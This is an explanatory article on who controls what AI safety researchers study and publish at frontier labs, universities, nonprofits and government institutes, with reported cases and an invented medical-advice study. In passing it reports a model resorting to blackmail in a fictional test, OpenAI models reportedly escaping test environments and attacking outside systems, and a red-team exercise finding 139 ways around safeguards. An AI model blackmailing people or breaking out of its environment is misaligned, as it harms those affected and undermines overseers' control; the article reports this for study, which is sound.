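# Who decides what AI safety researchers study and publish: frontier labs, universities, nonprofits and government compared

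## The two decisions and who can make them

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. A researcher might test whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, or study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Most professional safety researchers have one of four kinds of employer. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities employ professors and their students. Nonprofit research groups such as METR and Redwood Research run largely on grants and donations. Some governments have testing institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and an American one inside the Commerce Department.

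At each of these workplaces, someone has agenda control, the power to decide which research questions get people, money, computing power and model access. Someone also has publication control, the power to approve, change, delay or stop the release of a result. A person can have a lot of freedom to choose research questions but very little to publish the results, or the reverse.

### How the two come apart

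Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, spent seven years at Google, first in its Brain group and then in Google DeepMind after Brain and DeepMind merged. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he left. He had joined because he could work openly on the problems he thought most important, and he did not complain of being assigned different ones. He complained that getting a paper approved had become "considerably more difficult", and wrote that he was still publishing only because he was willing to force his way through whatever the rules were. This is one man's account, and he kept the specifics for his colleagues, but it does show a researcher who could choose his own questions and had to fight to publish his results.

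The Anthropic Fellows Program works the other way round. In its call for applicants, Anthropic describes a four-month placement in which the company's researchers pitch project ideas and the fellows choose among them, then shape the project with a mentor. The questions have to fit Anthropic's research priorities. Publication, on the other hand, is the whole aim, and over 65% of the 200 or more fellows since early 2025 have published work from their placement. (The figure does not separate papers that somebody stopped from projects that simply failed, as many four-month projects do.)

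A company that chooses the research question may have less need for a veto over publication, because it already knows roughly what kind of answer to expect. When researchers choose their own questions, any disagreement is more likely to surface once the paper is finished.

### The levers of agenda control

A manager can directly control what researchers study by assigning or forbidding topics. But researchers who choose their own topics can still be denied the staff, computing power or model access they need, or be held back by promotion criteria that don't reward the work.

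Staffing depends mostly on money. The American testing institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and a successor stayed only a few months. An institute with so little money and such unstable leadership will leave most questions unstudied, even if no one tells it to avoid them.

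Computing power limits what a study can attempt. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for it. If a high-end chip rents for $3 an hour, that pays for 5,000 hours, or roughly seven chips running day and night. This is ample for testing existing models and retraining small ones, but far too little to train a large model from scratch.

Model access matters because some questions can't be answered from outside the company. In a posting for the fellowship cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic told applicants that they would mainly use external infrastructure (open-source models and public APIs). A fellow on those terms will have trouble studying a model the company has not released. Researchers at other organizations depend even more on the company's goodwill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, examined an incident at OpenAI in *Brief independent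 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their investigation covered events between June 26 and July 13.

Promotion criteria influence these decisions more slowly, without anyone having to refuse anything. Carlini noted that some people at Anthropic have the job of building known good practice into the product, and that not everyone who works on security should publish. Someone whose promotion depends on the product is unlikely to spend a year on a paper. Hiring can have a similar effect. More than 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic, so a fellow choosing among the pitched projects may well be thinking about their next job.

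### The outcomes of publication control

Whoever holds publication control can approve a paper, edit it, delay it, refuse it, or make the process so unpleasant that nobody submits.

Edits can remove facts or change the tone. Wijk and her co-authors' report on OpenAI is an example of the first, and it includes an unusually useful notice that, except where marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers learn from this that the company could cut material, and they get some idea of how much the cuts matter. Changes of tone are harder to spot, because a reviewer can alter what readers take away while leaving every number in place. Carlini wanted papers free of public-relations puff and the hedging found in legal briefs, and he said DeepMind's leadership did not share his beliefs on this point.

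The best-known example of delay also comes from DeepMind. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers were barred from release for up to six months under an embargo, according to a second summary of the reporting, ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Others were never approved, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of models, and papers with comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light. Withholding sensitive information is ordinary commercial secrecy, but blocking unflattering comparisons should worry safety researchers more, since a safety finding about an employer's own model is very often unflattering.

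Delaying publication with no end date is close to refusing it. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted in its summary that testing was expected to continue. By November the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was still not publishing its research.

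The same department provides an earlier and plainer case of refusal. In late 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards body, held a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of the systems they tested. One of them, an academic, wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's report never came out. The reason is less certain. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people who told the magazine WIRED that NIST held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. The participant's academic post evidently made no difference to whether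 the official report was published, since it belonged to a government project.

Discouragement leaves the least evidence, because an outsider who counts refused papers will miss the ones that were never written. Carlini pushed his papers through, and he acknowledged how privileged he was to be able to quit a good job over the matter. A junior colleague with a visa or a mortgage to think about might reasonably have written about something else. Control over publication then also determines what gets studied, because researchers avoid questions when they expect the resulting paper to be refused.

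### The default rule at each employer

At a company, the employment contract normally gives the employer ownership of what its researchers produce and requires them to keep its information confidential, so they need the company's permission to publish. Carlini believed that Anthropic publishes its safety research but not its work on training better models, though he acknowledged that he had received assurances another recruit might not get.

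The norm at universities is academic freedom, which lets scholars choose their questions and publish their results without the institution's permission. The *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed between the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges, provides the standard American wording: "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results". It covers researchers who do not teach and those still on probation for tenure, but it assumes that they do their other duties adequately, and research for money requires an understanding with the university. The statement is legally binding only where a contract or law makes it so, and it does not oblige anyone to fund the research.

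A nonprofit's choice of what to study depends heavily on the terms of its grants. It may spend a restricted grant only on the project the funder approved, but it may spend general support as it chooses. The group's leadership usually makes the final decision on publication, unless it has signed over some of that power to a funder or to a company that gave it access to a model.

In government, researchers need permission from a government body, called release approval, to publish unclassified work. Classification legally marks information as secret and makes unauthorised disclosure punishable. A security clearance lets a person see classified information but not publish it.

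A government scientist's protection against political pressure depends partly on department policy, which can change. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, found that the Commerce Department had deleted the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. CAISSI belongs to the same department, although the deletion followed a Census Bureau report with ties to a Trump-aligned think tank and so was not aimed at AI research in particular. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

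These rules differ between countries. European governments define freedom of research broadly enough to cover both decisions, the choice of question and the open publication of the result, but their joint commitment to it is weak. All 27 EU member states, the European Commission and six other countries have signed the Bonn Declaration on Freedom of Scientific Research, but Research Professional News' *German initiative also wins backing of six non-EU countries* describes the commitment as non-binding. The European Parliament called for a separate EU law with minimum standards for researchers' rights in its *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act*. The United States and the United Kingdom, where most of the public examples of AI safety researchers winning or losing control of their work come from, are not among the declaration's listed signatories.

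### An invented case: the medical-advice study

Suppose a company releases a chatbot and reports that 1% of its answers to health questions are dangerous. A researcher doubts the figure. She writes 2,000 questions of the kind patients ask, collects one answer to each, and pays two doctors to grade every answer. They judge 60 of the answers, or 3%, dangerous. If the company's figure held for these questions, she should have seen about 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The company might still object that her questions are harder than the ones it used.

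The computing needed for the answers might cost a few hundred dollars at most. The doctors' time costs more, because at three minutes per answer they need 200 hours in total, so the first person who has to agree is whoever controls the money to pay them.

If she works for the company that made the chatbot, her manager has to let her start the study, and the company's reviewers have to let her release a paper that contradicts the company's published number. At a rival lab she would need the same two permissions from people with different worries, such as whether the paper will look like an attack on a competitor or provoke one in return.

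A professor who already has funding can start a study, while a doctoral student needs a supervisor's support. Either may also need an ethics board's approval if the questions come from real patients. The authors then decide on release, unless a hospital or company supplied data under a contract that lets it review the paper. At a nonprofit, the research director must approve the start of the study, as must the funder if the only available money is a restricted grant. The group's leadership decides on release. In a government institute, the leadership assigns the work, and the finished paper needs approval for release, possibly from the parent department as well. At CAISSI in November 2026, she might have been able to run the whole study but had no way to publish it.

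Whether the researcher also needs the chatbot maker's consent depends on her access and her co-authors. If she uses the chatbot as any paying customer would, the company has no say over her draft, although it can set terms of use and close her account. If she asks for special access, such as to the original test questions, the company can require the right to review her draft in return. If she takes on a co-author from a lab, the paper also needs that lab's permission, even if her university would never have asked to see it.

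## Finding out who sets the research agenda at a frontier lab

In the invented case of the medical-advice study, the lab researcher first needed her manager's agreement, and her manager works within limits set by others. Executives set the company's goals and divide up its computing power. Team leads choose which ideas to support with their share, and an approaching launch can pull their staff onto other work. A researcher's own proposal has to fit within the computing power and staff time that remain.

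Labs rarely explain their research decisions in public. Much of the evidence comes from staff who talked to reporters, often around the time they left. People who leave over a refused project are more likely to talk than people whose projects were approved.

### How a question gets chosen

OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report that drew on 10 current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were often refused or given too little to validate their research.

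Too few computing credits can be as bad as none. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change in training makes a model less likely to deceive its users. Training runs vary by chance, so she needs several models with the change and several without it. If she gets only enough credits to train one of each, she will use them all and still be unable to tell whether the change or chance caused any difference.

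Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment, and that it included "hundreds of bottom-up projects". The staff's complaint could still be true, because those projects could share a small budget and most of the long-term research could be about language models. Neither Chen nor the staff gave a figure for safety research.

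Senior researchers' scientific judgments also affect the agenda. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had spent seven years at OpenAI, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his requests for computing power and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. He may well have been right, and somebody has to choose between approaches when computing power is scarce. A newcomer would usually ask for far less, which may be easier to get, but would also have less standing to contest a refusal.

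The same report describes two other departures more closely related to safety. Andrea Vallone led research on model policy and was responsible for protecting the mental health of users who become attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with her exit called this mission "impossible". Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested when he left that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. If he was right, the company's interests had begun to affect which conclusions its researchers could comfortably reach, as well as which questions they asked.

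Individual proposals probably do best when they need little from anyone else. A proposal to train large models competes with the company's main product for chips.

### Release work and longer-term research

Some safety work exists because the company wants to release a model. Before a launch, researchers test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and try to fix any bad behaviour they find. Company policy largely determines the questions, and the launch date sets the deadline. The researchers can still choose how to run a test, which takes skill, and they can study the newest model before anyone outside the company.

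Longer-term research can include finding ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors, or working out how a model arrives at its answers. Researchers on these projects usually have more say over what they study. But the company can launch products without their results, so executives can postpone the work with few immediate consequences.

One department may handle both alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Johannes Heidecke's work covered both as OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. That month Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace, that release cycles had become much shorter, and that the company had bigger coordination problems around safety than ever before, Zeff reported in Wired.

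Faster releases can reduce research time even if no one decides to cut research. Suppose a team spends six weeks on release tests for each model. With a new model every six months, the tests take 12 weeks a year and leave 40 for everything else. With a new model every two months, they take 36 weeks and leave 16. Unless the company hires more testers or automates the tests, the team's written research plan can stay the same while the time to carry it out falls by more than half.

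### OpenAI's team changes

In 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling artificial superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than all humans combined. It pledged the team 20% of its computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

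Other safety staff had been leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the about 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought those leaving were giving up one by one. The numbers are a former employee's estimate, but they suggest that a research agenda can shrink a good deal without an announcement.

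OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and other teams absorbed it. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, took over some of the work. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage did not specify what the remaining staff would do.

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and transferred the seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). The Next Web describes the team as the successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI had set it up to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. That is a much vaguer job than Superalignment's, which was to find technical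 methods of control, so the technical agenda may not have passed to Mission Alignment.

The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who was a vice-president of research and head of alignment and is now vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen cited the coordination problems and said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

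There is a reasonable case for this. A separate team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except object, whereas researchers who are present during training can suggest a different way to train it. Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Both effects could occur together. Researchers studying the next model might gain access and influence from the merger, while those whose work will take three years, or might delay a launch, could lose them.

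A month later, a dispute arose over OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects and that nobody appears to have lost a job, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin worried that no single group now considers all the risks together. A researcher interested in how those risks combine would have more trouble finding a manager responsible for the question.

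None of these changes proves that OpenAI stopped any particular study. Staff who move to another team may take their projects with them, but they also get a new manager with other priorities. Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI dissolved three safety teams and merged the rest into research, so a project that needed two years had a fair chance of outlasting the team it started in. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a Wired report that the alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems.

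Changes to OpenAI's safety teams are easy to count because the teams have memorable names and reporters follow them closely. The lack of a similar list of changes for Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that its researchers have more settled agendas.

### DeepMind's turn towards Gemini

Google DeepMind built its reputation on open-ended science, but has since organised itself more tightly around Gemini. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

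The most striking example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Even so, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors during the preceding year. Some went to Gemini projects, while others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Many of those moves kept people in science, and a team that has largely solved its problem may welcome a new one.

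AlphaFold was not a safety project, so it shows only indirectly how DeepMind treats safety research. Google's general practice is more informative. When something there is underperforming, the usual response is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities", according to one anonymous engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. A Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. That promise concerns the lab's independence from the rest of Google, and DeepMind's own leaders could still assign every project.

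### What company and university researchers publish

Published papers give a broader view than departures do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. It used 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, collected from a public research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. A keyword search followed by a language model's check identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers, and a model then sorted each into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. Institutions shared credit for joint papers in proportion to their number of authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

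Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluating models, mostly before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

The headline result is that few papers mention harms that arise once people use the products. A keyword search for eight areas, including medicine, finance and misinformation, matched only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are percentages of all the generative-AI papers, not just the safety papers. The overall gap is small, but the two groups differ much more in individual areas. The table gives the counts for six of them, with rates calculated from each group's total output (3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers after the adjustment for authorship).

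| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Companies published on misinformation and medicine at well under half the universities' rate. They published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which is consistent with commercial interest guiding the choice, since customers notice wrong answers. Both groups published little on flattery and persuasion, at almost the same rate. Some counts were as low as six, so a few more or fewer papers would change these comparisons.

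Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a school of thought that treats the model itself as the main source of catastrophic risk. The two causes would have different implications for researchers' freedom. Someone who studies alignment because she thinks it is the most important problem has chosen her question, even if the company likes the choice. A count of papers doesn't show which researchers made that choice and which wanted to study misinformation but couldn't get the staff.

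The dataset also cannot separate control over what gets studied from control over what gets published. A company may have few papers on a topic because nobody studied it, because the results stayed inside a product team, or because reviewers stopped the papers. The dataset leaves out system cards, the reports companies issue with new models, so it misses much of the release testing. The keyword search can also miss relevant papers. Its medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", but an abstract about doctors grading a chatbot's advice to patients might contain neither. The data end before any of the 2026 reorganisations.

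Strauss and colleagues wrote that the shift in emphasis broadly confirms earlier work by Delaney and colleagues and by Toner and Acharya. The agreement with Delaney's group is weaker support than it seems, partly because Strauss and colleagues reused some of that group's data. Delaney's group also covered only technical research on models before deployment, so it could not have detected a shortage of research on what happens after deployment.

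Judging by the figures, a lab seems a natural employer for someone who wants to work on alignment or testing. Someone who wants to study how chatbots spread misinformation should ask a lab for recent examples of such work before assuming they could do it there.

### Bengio's argument for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks safety-minded researchers should not work at frontier labs. In an open letter published in October 2026, he argued that the labs' safety efforts do too little to slow a dangerous race, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship (Bengio, 2026). He also wrote that the labs had made safety research a lower priority.

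Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit developing what it considers safer AI, and the letter is also a recruitment appeal. His claim fits the complaints about computing power at OpenAI and Leike's reason for resigning. It fits less well with the paper counts, in which safety makes up a larger share of papers at companies than at universities. However, those counts stop in March 2025 and include safety work that helps to ship a product.

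He concedes the other side's best argument, that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But that advantage depends on whether researchers can direct those resources at their own questions, and those with no say over computing power or assignments have much less of it than the company's total budget implies. Access to colleagues does not guarantee influence over the company either. Alex Turner, who spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's deal to supply Gemini to the Pentagon. He had argued against the deal internally for months and tried to enlist the chief scientist, without success.

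Whether Bengio's advice suits someone depends partly on their job. It applies more to a researcher whose long-term project keeps losing staff to launches than to one whose work requires an unreleased model and whose team reliably gets access to one.

### What a candidate can check

A candidate can ask who has the power to reassign the team and when that person last did so. The hiring manager may sincerely support a project but have no control over whether the team exists next year. The candidate can also trace the chain of managers up to the executive who is also responsible for launches, and ask what happens when a release and a research project need the same people. The number of weeks the team spent on release work last year is a better guide to future research time than a general promise.

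Promises of computing power need similar care, because a percentage means little until the company says what it is a percentage of. If a company promises a team a fifth of the chips it owns today and then doubles its stock every year, the team's share falls to a tenth after one year and a fortieth after three. The share would stay at a fifth if the promise covered whatever the company owns at the time. The candidate should ask which of these the offer means, how long it lasts and who can take the chips back during a launch. People already on the team can say what they requested last year and what they received. If everyone applies for computing power project by project, the team has no guaranteed amount, though it may still do well in practice.

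A prospective hire can also ask what happened to the team's projects from last year. Suppose the team started ten, of which three led to papers, two changed how the company trains its models, one is still running and four stopped. That would be normal if the four ideas failed, but if all four stopped because staff were moved to a launch, a new hire should expect the same to happen to their own projects. A manager may be unable to describe confidential projects but can usually give the numbers and the general reasons, and former team members may be willing to say whether they agree with that account.

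## Taking a safety paper through a lab's publication review

Once a lab researcher has a result, her employer reviews the paper before publication and can demand changes or refuse to release it. Brundage mentioned in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, in October 2024, that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules for this review, so the company has had written rules for years. But none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seems to have published its full procedure.

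### The stages of a review

The stages below are pieced together from several companies, and a small paper may skip some of them.

Early screening happens before a paper is drafted. In 2022 DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how several fields handle dangerous findings. A committee like this can warn a team that its result will be hard to release before the team has spent a year on the work.

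The author's manager usually reads the draft first and decides whether it is ready. A manager who likes the paper may also have to defend it later. By April 2025, DeepMind researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*.

Lawyers look for private data, broken contracts and sentences that might sound bad in court. Security staff look for details that would help someone steal a model or misuse it. Departing researchers have said little about either group and more about communications staff. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also said that the communications and lobbying departments increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied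 that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but did not address the point about publication.

Someone senior then weighs the objections and makes the final decision.

Each extra reviewer makes a paper more likely to be changed as well as delayed. If five people review each paper, and each independently passes 90% of drafts without changes, only about 59% of drafts (0.9 to the fifth power) will get through untouched. If the reviewers each take a week and work one after another, the review takes five weeks, or ten if a late change sends the paper back to the start. Either delay could easily cause a missed conference deadline.

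### Five grounds for refusal

A reviewer might object to a paper because it contains hazardous information, meaning true findings that could help someone cause serious harm if published. Other common grounds for objection are trade secrets, legal exposure, embarrassment and scientific quality. Authors need to know which objection they face, because each calls for a different response.

| Ground | What the reviewer should be able to name | What should settle the objection |
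|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information | The harm someone could do with the paper but not without it | Removing the method, or waiting until there is a fix |
| Trade secrets | The detail a competitor could copy | Removing that detail and keeping the result |
| Legal exposure | The law, the contract or the likely lawsuit | Getting consent, or changing the data or wording |
| Scientific quality | The mistake or the missing experiment | Correcting the mistake or running the experiment |
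| Embarrassment | Often only a worry about how the paper will look | Often only a different result |

An author can test a reviewer's objection by imagining the same paper with the opposite result. If the objection would disappear, it was probably about embarrassment. By contrast, instructions for getting past a model's safeguards are just as dangerous in a paper that makes the company look good, and too small a sample undermines a favourable result as much as an unfavourable one. The test works less well for legal objections, since an unfavourable result can bring lawsuits that a favourable one would not. In that case the author should ask the lawyer to explain who might sue and for what.

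Suppose the researcher in the medical-advice study works for the company whose figure she disputes. The company had reported that 1% of answers were dangerous, and she found 60 in 2,000 (3%). A reviewer concerned with quality might ask how her two doctors settled their disagreements. If both had independently called 40 of the answers dangerous and agreed on the other 20 only after discussion, the strictest count would be 2%, still double the company's figure, and she can report both numbers. The lawyer might ask whether the questions came from real patients, and she can reply that she wrote them herself. Security staff might worry about an answer that names a lethal dose, and she can cut that example without affecting the 3%. Because she used only the public chatbot, the paper seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

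A reviewer who still objects after all this probably objects to the number of dangerous answers. The researcher could ask whether anyone would have wanted a third doctor if she had found 10 instead of 60.

It is also suspicious when reviewers' objections keep changing. A researcher might fix the grading and hear that the examples are hazardous, then remove the examples and hear about legal risk. One such change means little, because reviewers do sometimes notice problems late, but a long run of them is a reason for suspicion. It helps to get the first set of objections in writing.

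Many publication decisions are made for more than one reason. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues). Nobody outside the company could tell how much each reason counted, but an author inside it could at least ask which details would have to be left out for safety alone.

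### Google DeepMind since 2025

DeepMind's six-month embargo covered generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. The scientists who described it to the Financial Times in spring 2025 said the stricter rules were meant to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web. Protecting trade secrets is a sensible reason to delay a paper that explains how to build a better model.

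DeepMind reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as unflattering comparisons with Gemini, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily adds that DeepMind stopped some papers about flaws in other companies' systems because it did not want to appear "hostile". So the reviewers were not simply favouring Google. In a way this is worse for the public than favouritism, because companies acting as ordinary rivals would at least expose each other's faults.

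A fixed delay can also do more damage than it seems to. If a company releases a new model every two months and holds a paper for six, the paper will describe a model three versions old by the time it comes out. The company can then truthfully say that the findings are out of date.

DeepMind replied in 2025 that it still shared a lot of research with academia, and acknowledged that its policy had changed. Google DeepMind's *Publications* page supports the claim about sharing, as it lists 269 papers with dates as late as 29 November 2026. One from September 2026 is about hidden backdoors that could be used to steal data, so reviewers still approve at least some research on attacks. But the page is only a selection, and it omits whatever the reviewers refused. The Financial Times's sources were mostly anonymous, though Carlini, who announced his move to Anthropic in March 2025, made a similar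 complaint under his own name. It is unclear whether the embargo still applied in late 2026.

### OpenAI and research on policy and jobs

Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years partly because he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He attributed this to the company's prominence and to its outputs being "reviewed from so many different angles".

He thought that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, but that they had become too much for him. He still thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should do so, and that policy research was more likely than safety or security research to be better done elsewhere. He also wanted to be less biased. He knew that people discounted what he said because he worked at OpenAI, and they would have done so even if it had approved every paper he wrote.

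Obsolete's *End of an Era* treats Brundage's remarks on publication as a hint of larger frustrations. That is possible, since he was still hoping to publish a paper with OpenAI on levels of AI capability and so had a reason to be polite. But he had also written some of the rules himself, and may simply have meant what he said.

A paper's topic seems to matter a lot at OpenAI. A former policy researcher there, speaking anonymously in 2025, said that approval had come to require more and more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of the technical staff, also speaking anonymously, said that the Superalignment team, which existed only until May 2024, had mostly been free to publish. Both accounts could be accurate, because a technical paper about supervising future models worries lobbyists less than a paper about regulation.

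The person who finds a problem is often unable to fix it. If the lab required a solution before publication, the medical-advice paper would have to wait until somebody made the chatbot safer, while patients went on relying on the 1% figure.

The dispute over OpenAI's economic research was about a more commercially sensitive subject, whether AI will cost people their jobs. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on possible harm to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Cunningham, one of those who left, described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" in his farewell message in September 2025, according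 to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He now works at METR.

The team's place in OpenAI makes the complaint more plausible. Chatterji, the chief economist who ran it, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Researchers whose boss reports to the person in charge of the company's public image can probably tell which findings the company would welcome. The team had recently published one such finding, that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

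OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it had put AI into the world, so people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes".

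Friedlander's answer does not refute the main complaint, since a team can grow while its more pessimistic papers go unpublished. Kwon's is harder to judge. He may have meant that OpenAI should help fix the problems it finds, which few people would dispute. But the same principle could also justify holding back a bad result until the company has something reassuring to publish with it, which would be very close to what the policy researcher described.

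OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework* (April 2026), which warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. Its *Economic Research Exchange* invited outside researchers to submit proposals by July 2026, and said it would judge them on rigour and fit with OpenAI's priorities, among other things. Both count slightly in the company's favour, but an in-house paper showing that some group of workers had lost income because of ChatGPT would be better evidence. An economist thinking of joining the Exchange should check whether the contract lets OpenAI review drafts.

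### Anthropic and the cost of writing things up

A few Anthropic researchers have described a freer arrangement. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff said anonymously that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. In 2025 another leading researcher, also speaking anonymously, told the same person that staff were generally very free to publish and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These two accounts may not represent the experience of other staff.

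Anthropic's releases are better evidence. In May 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and much of the press coverage made the company look reckless. A lab that refused embarrassing papers would surely have refused this one. Unfortunately, the coverage also gave communications staff at other labs an argument for refusing similar papers.

The freedom to publish applies to safety research, and the company has to decide what that includes. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. But the same work can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings of a model's answers partly as a safety technique, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. If a researcher submitted a similar idea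 as a safety paper today, reviewers might classify it as capabilities research.

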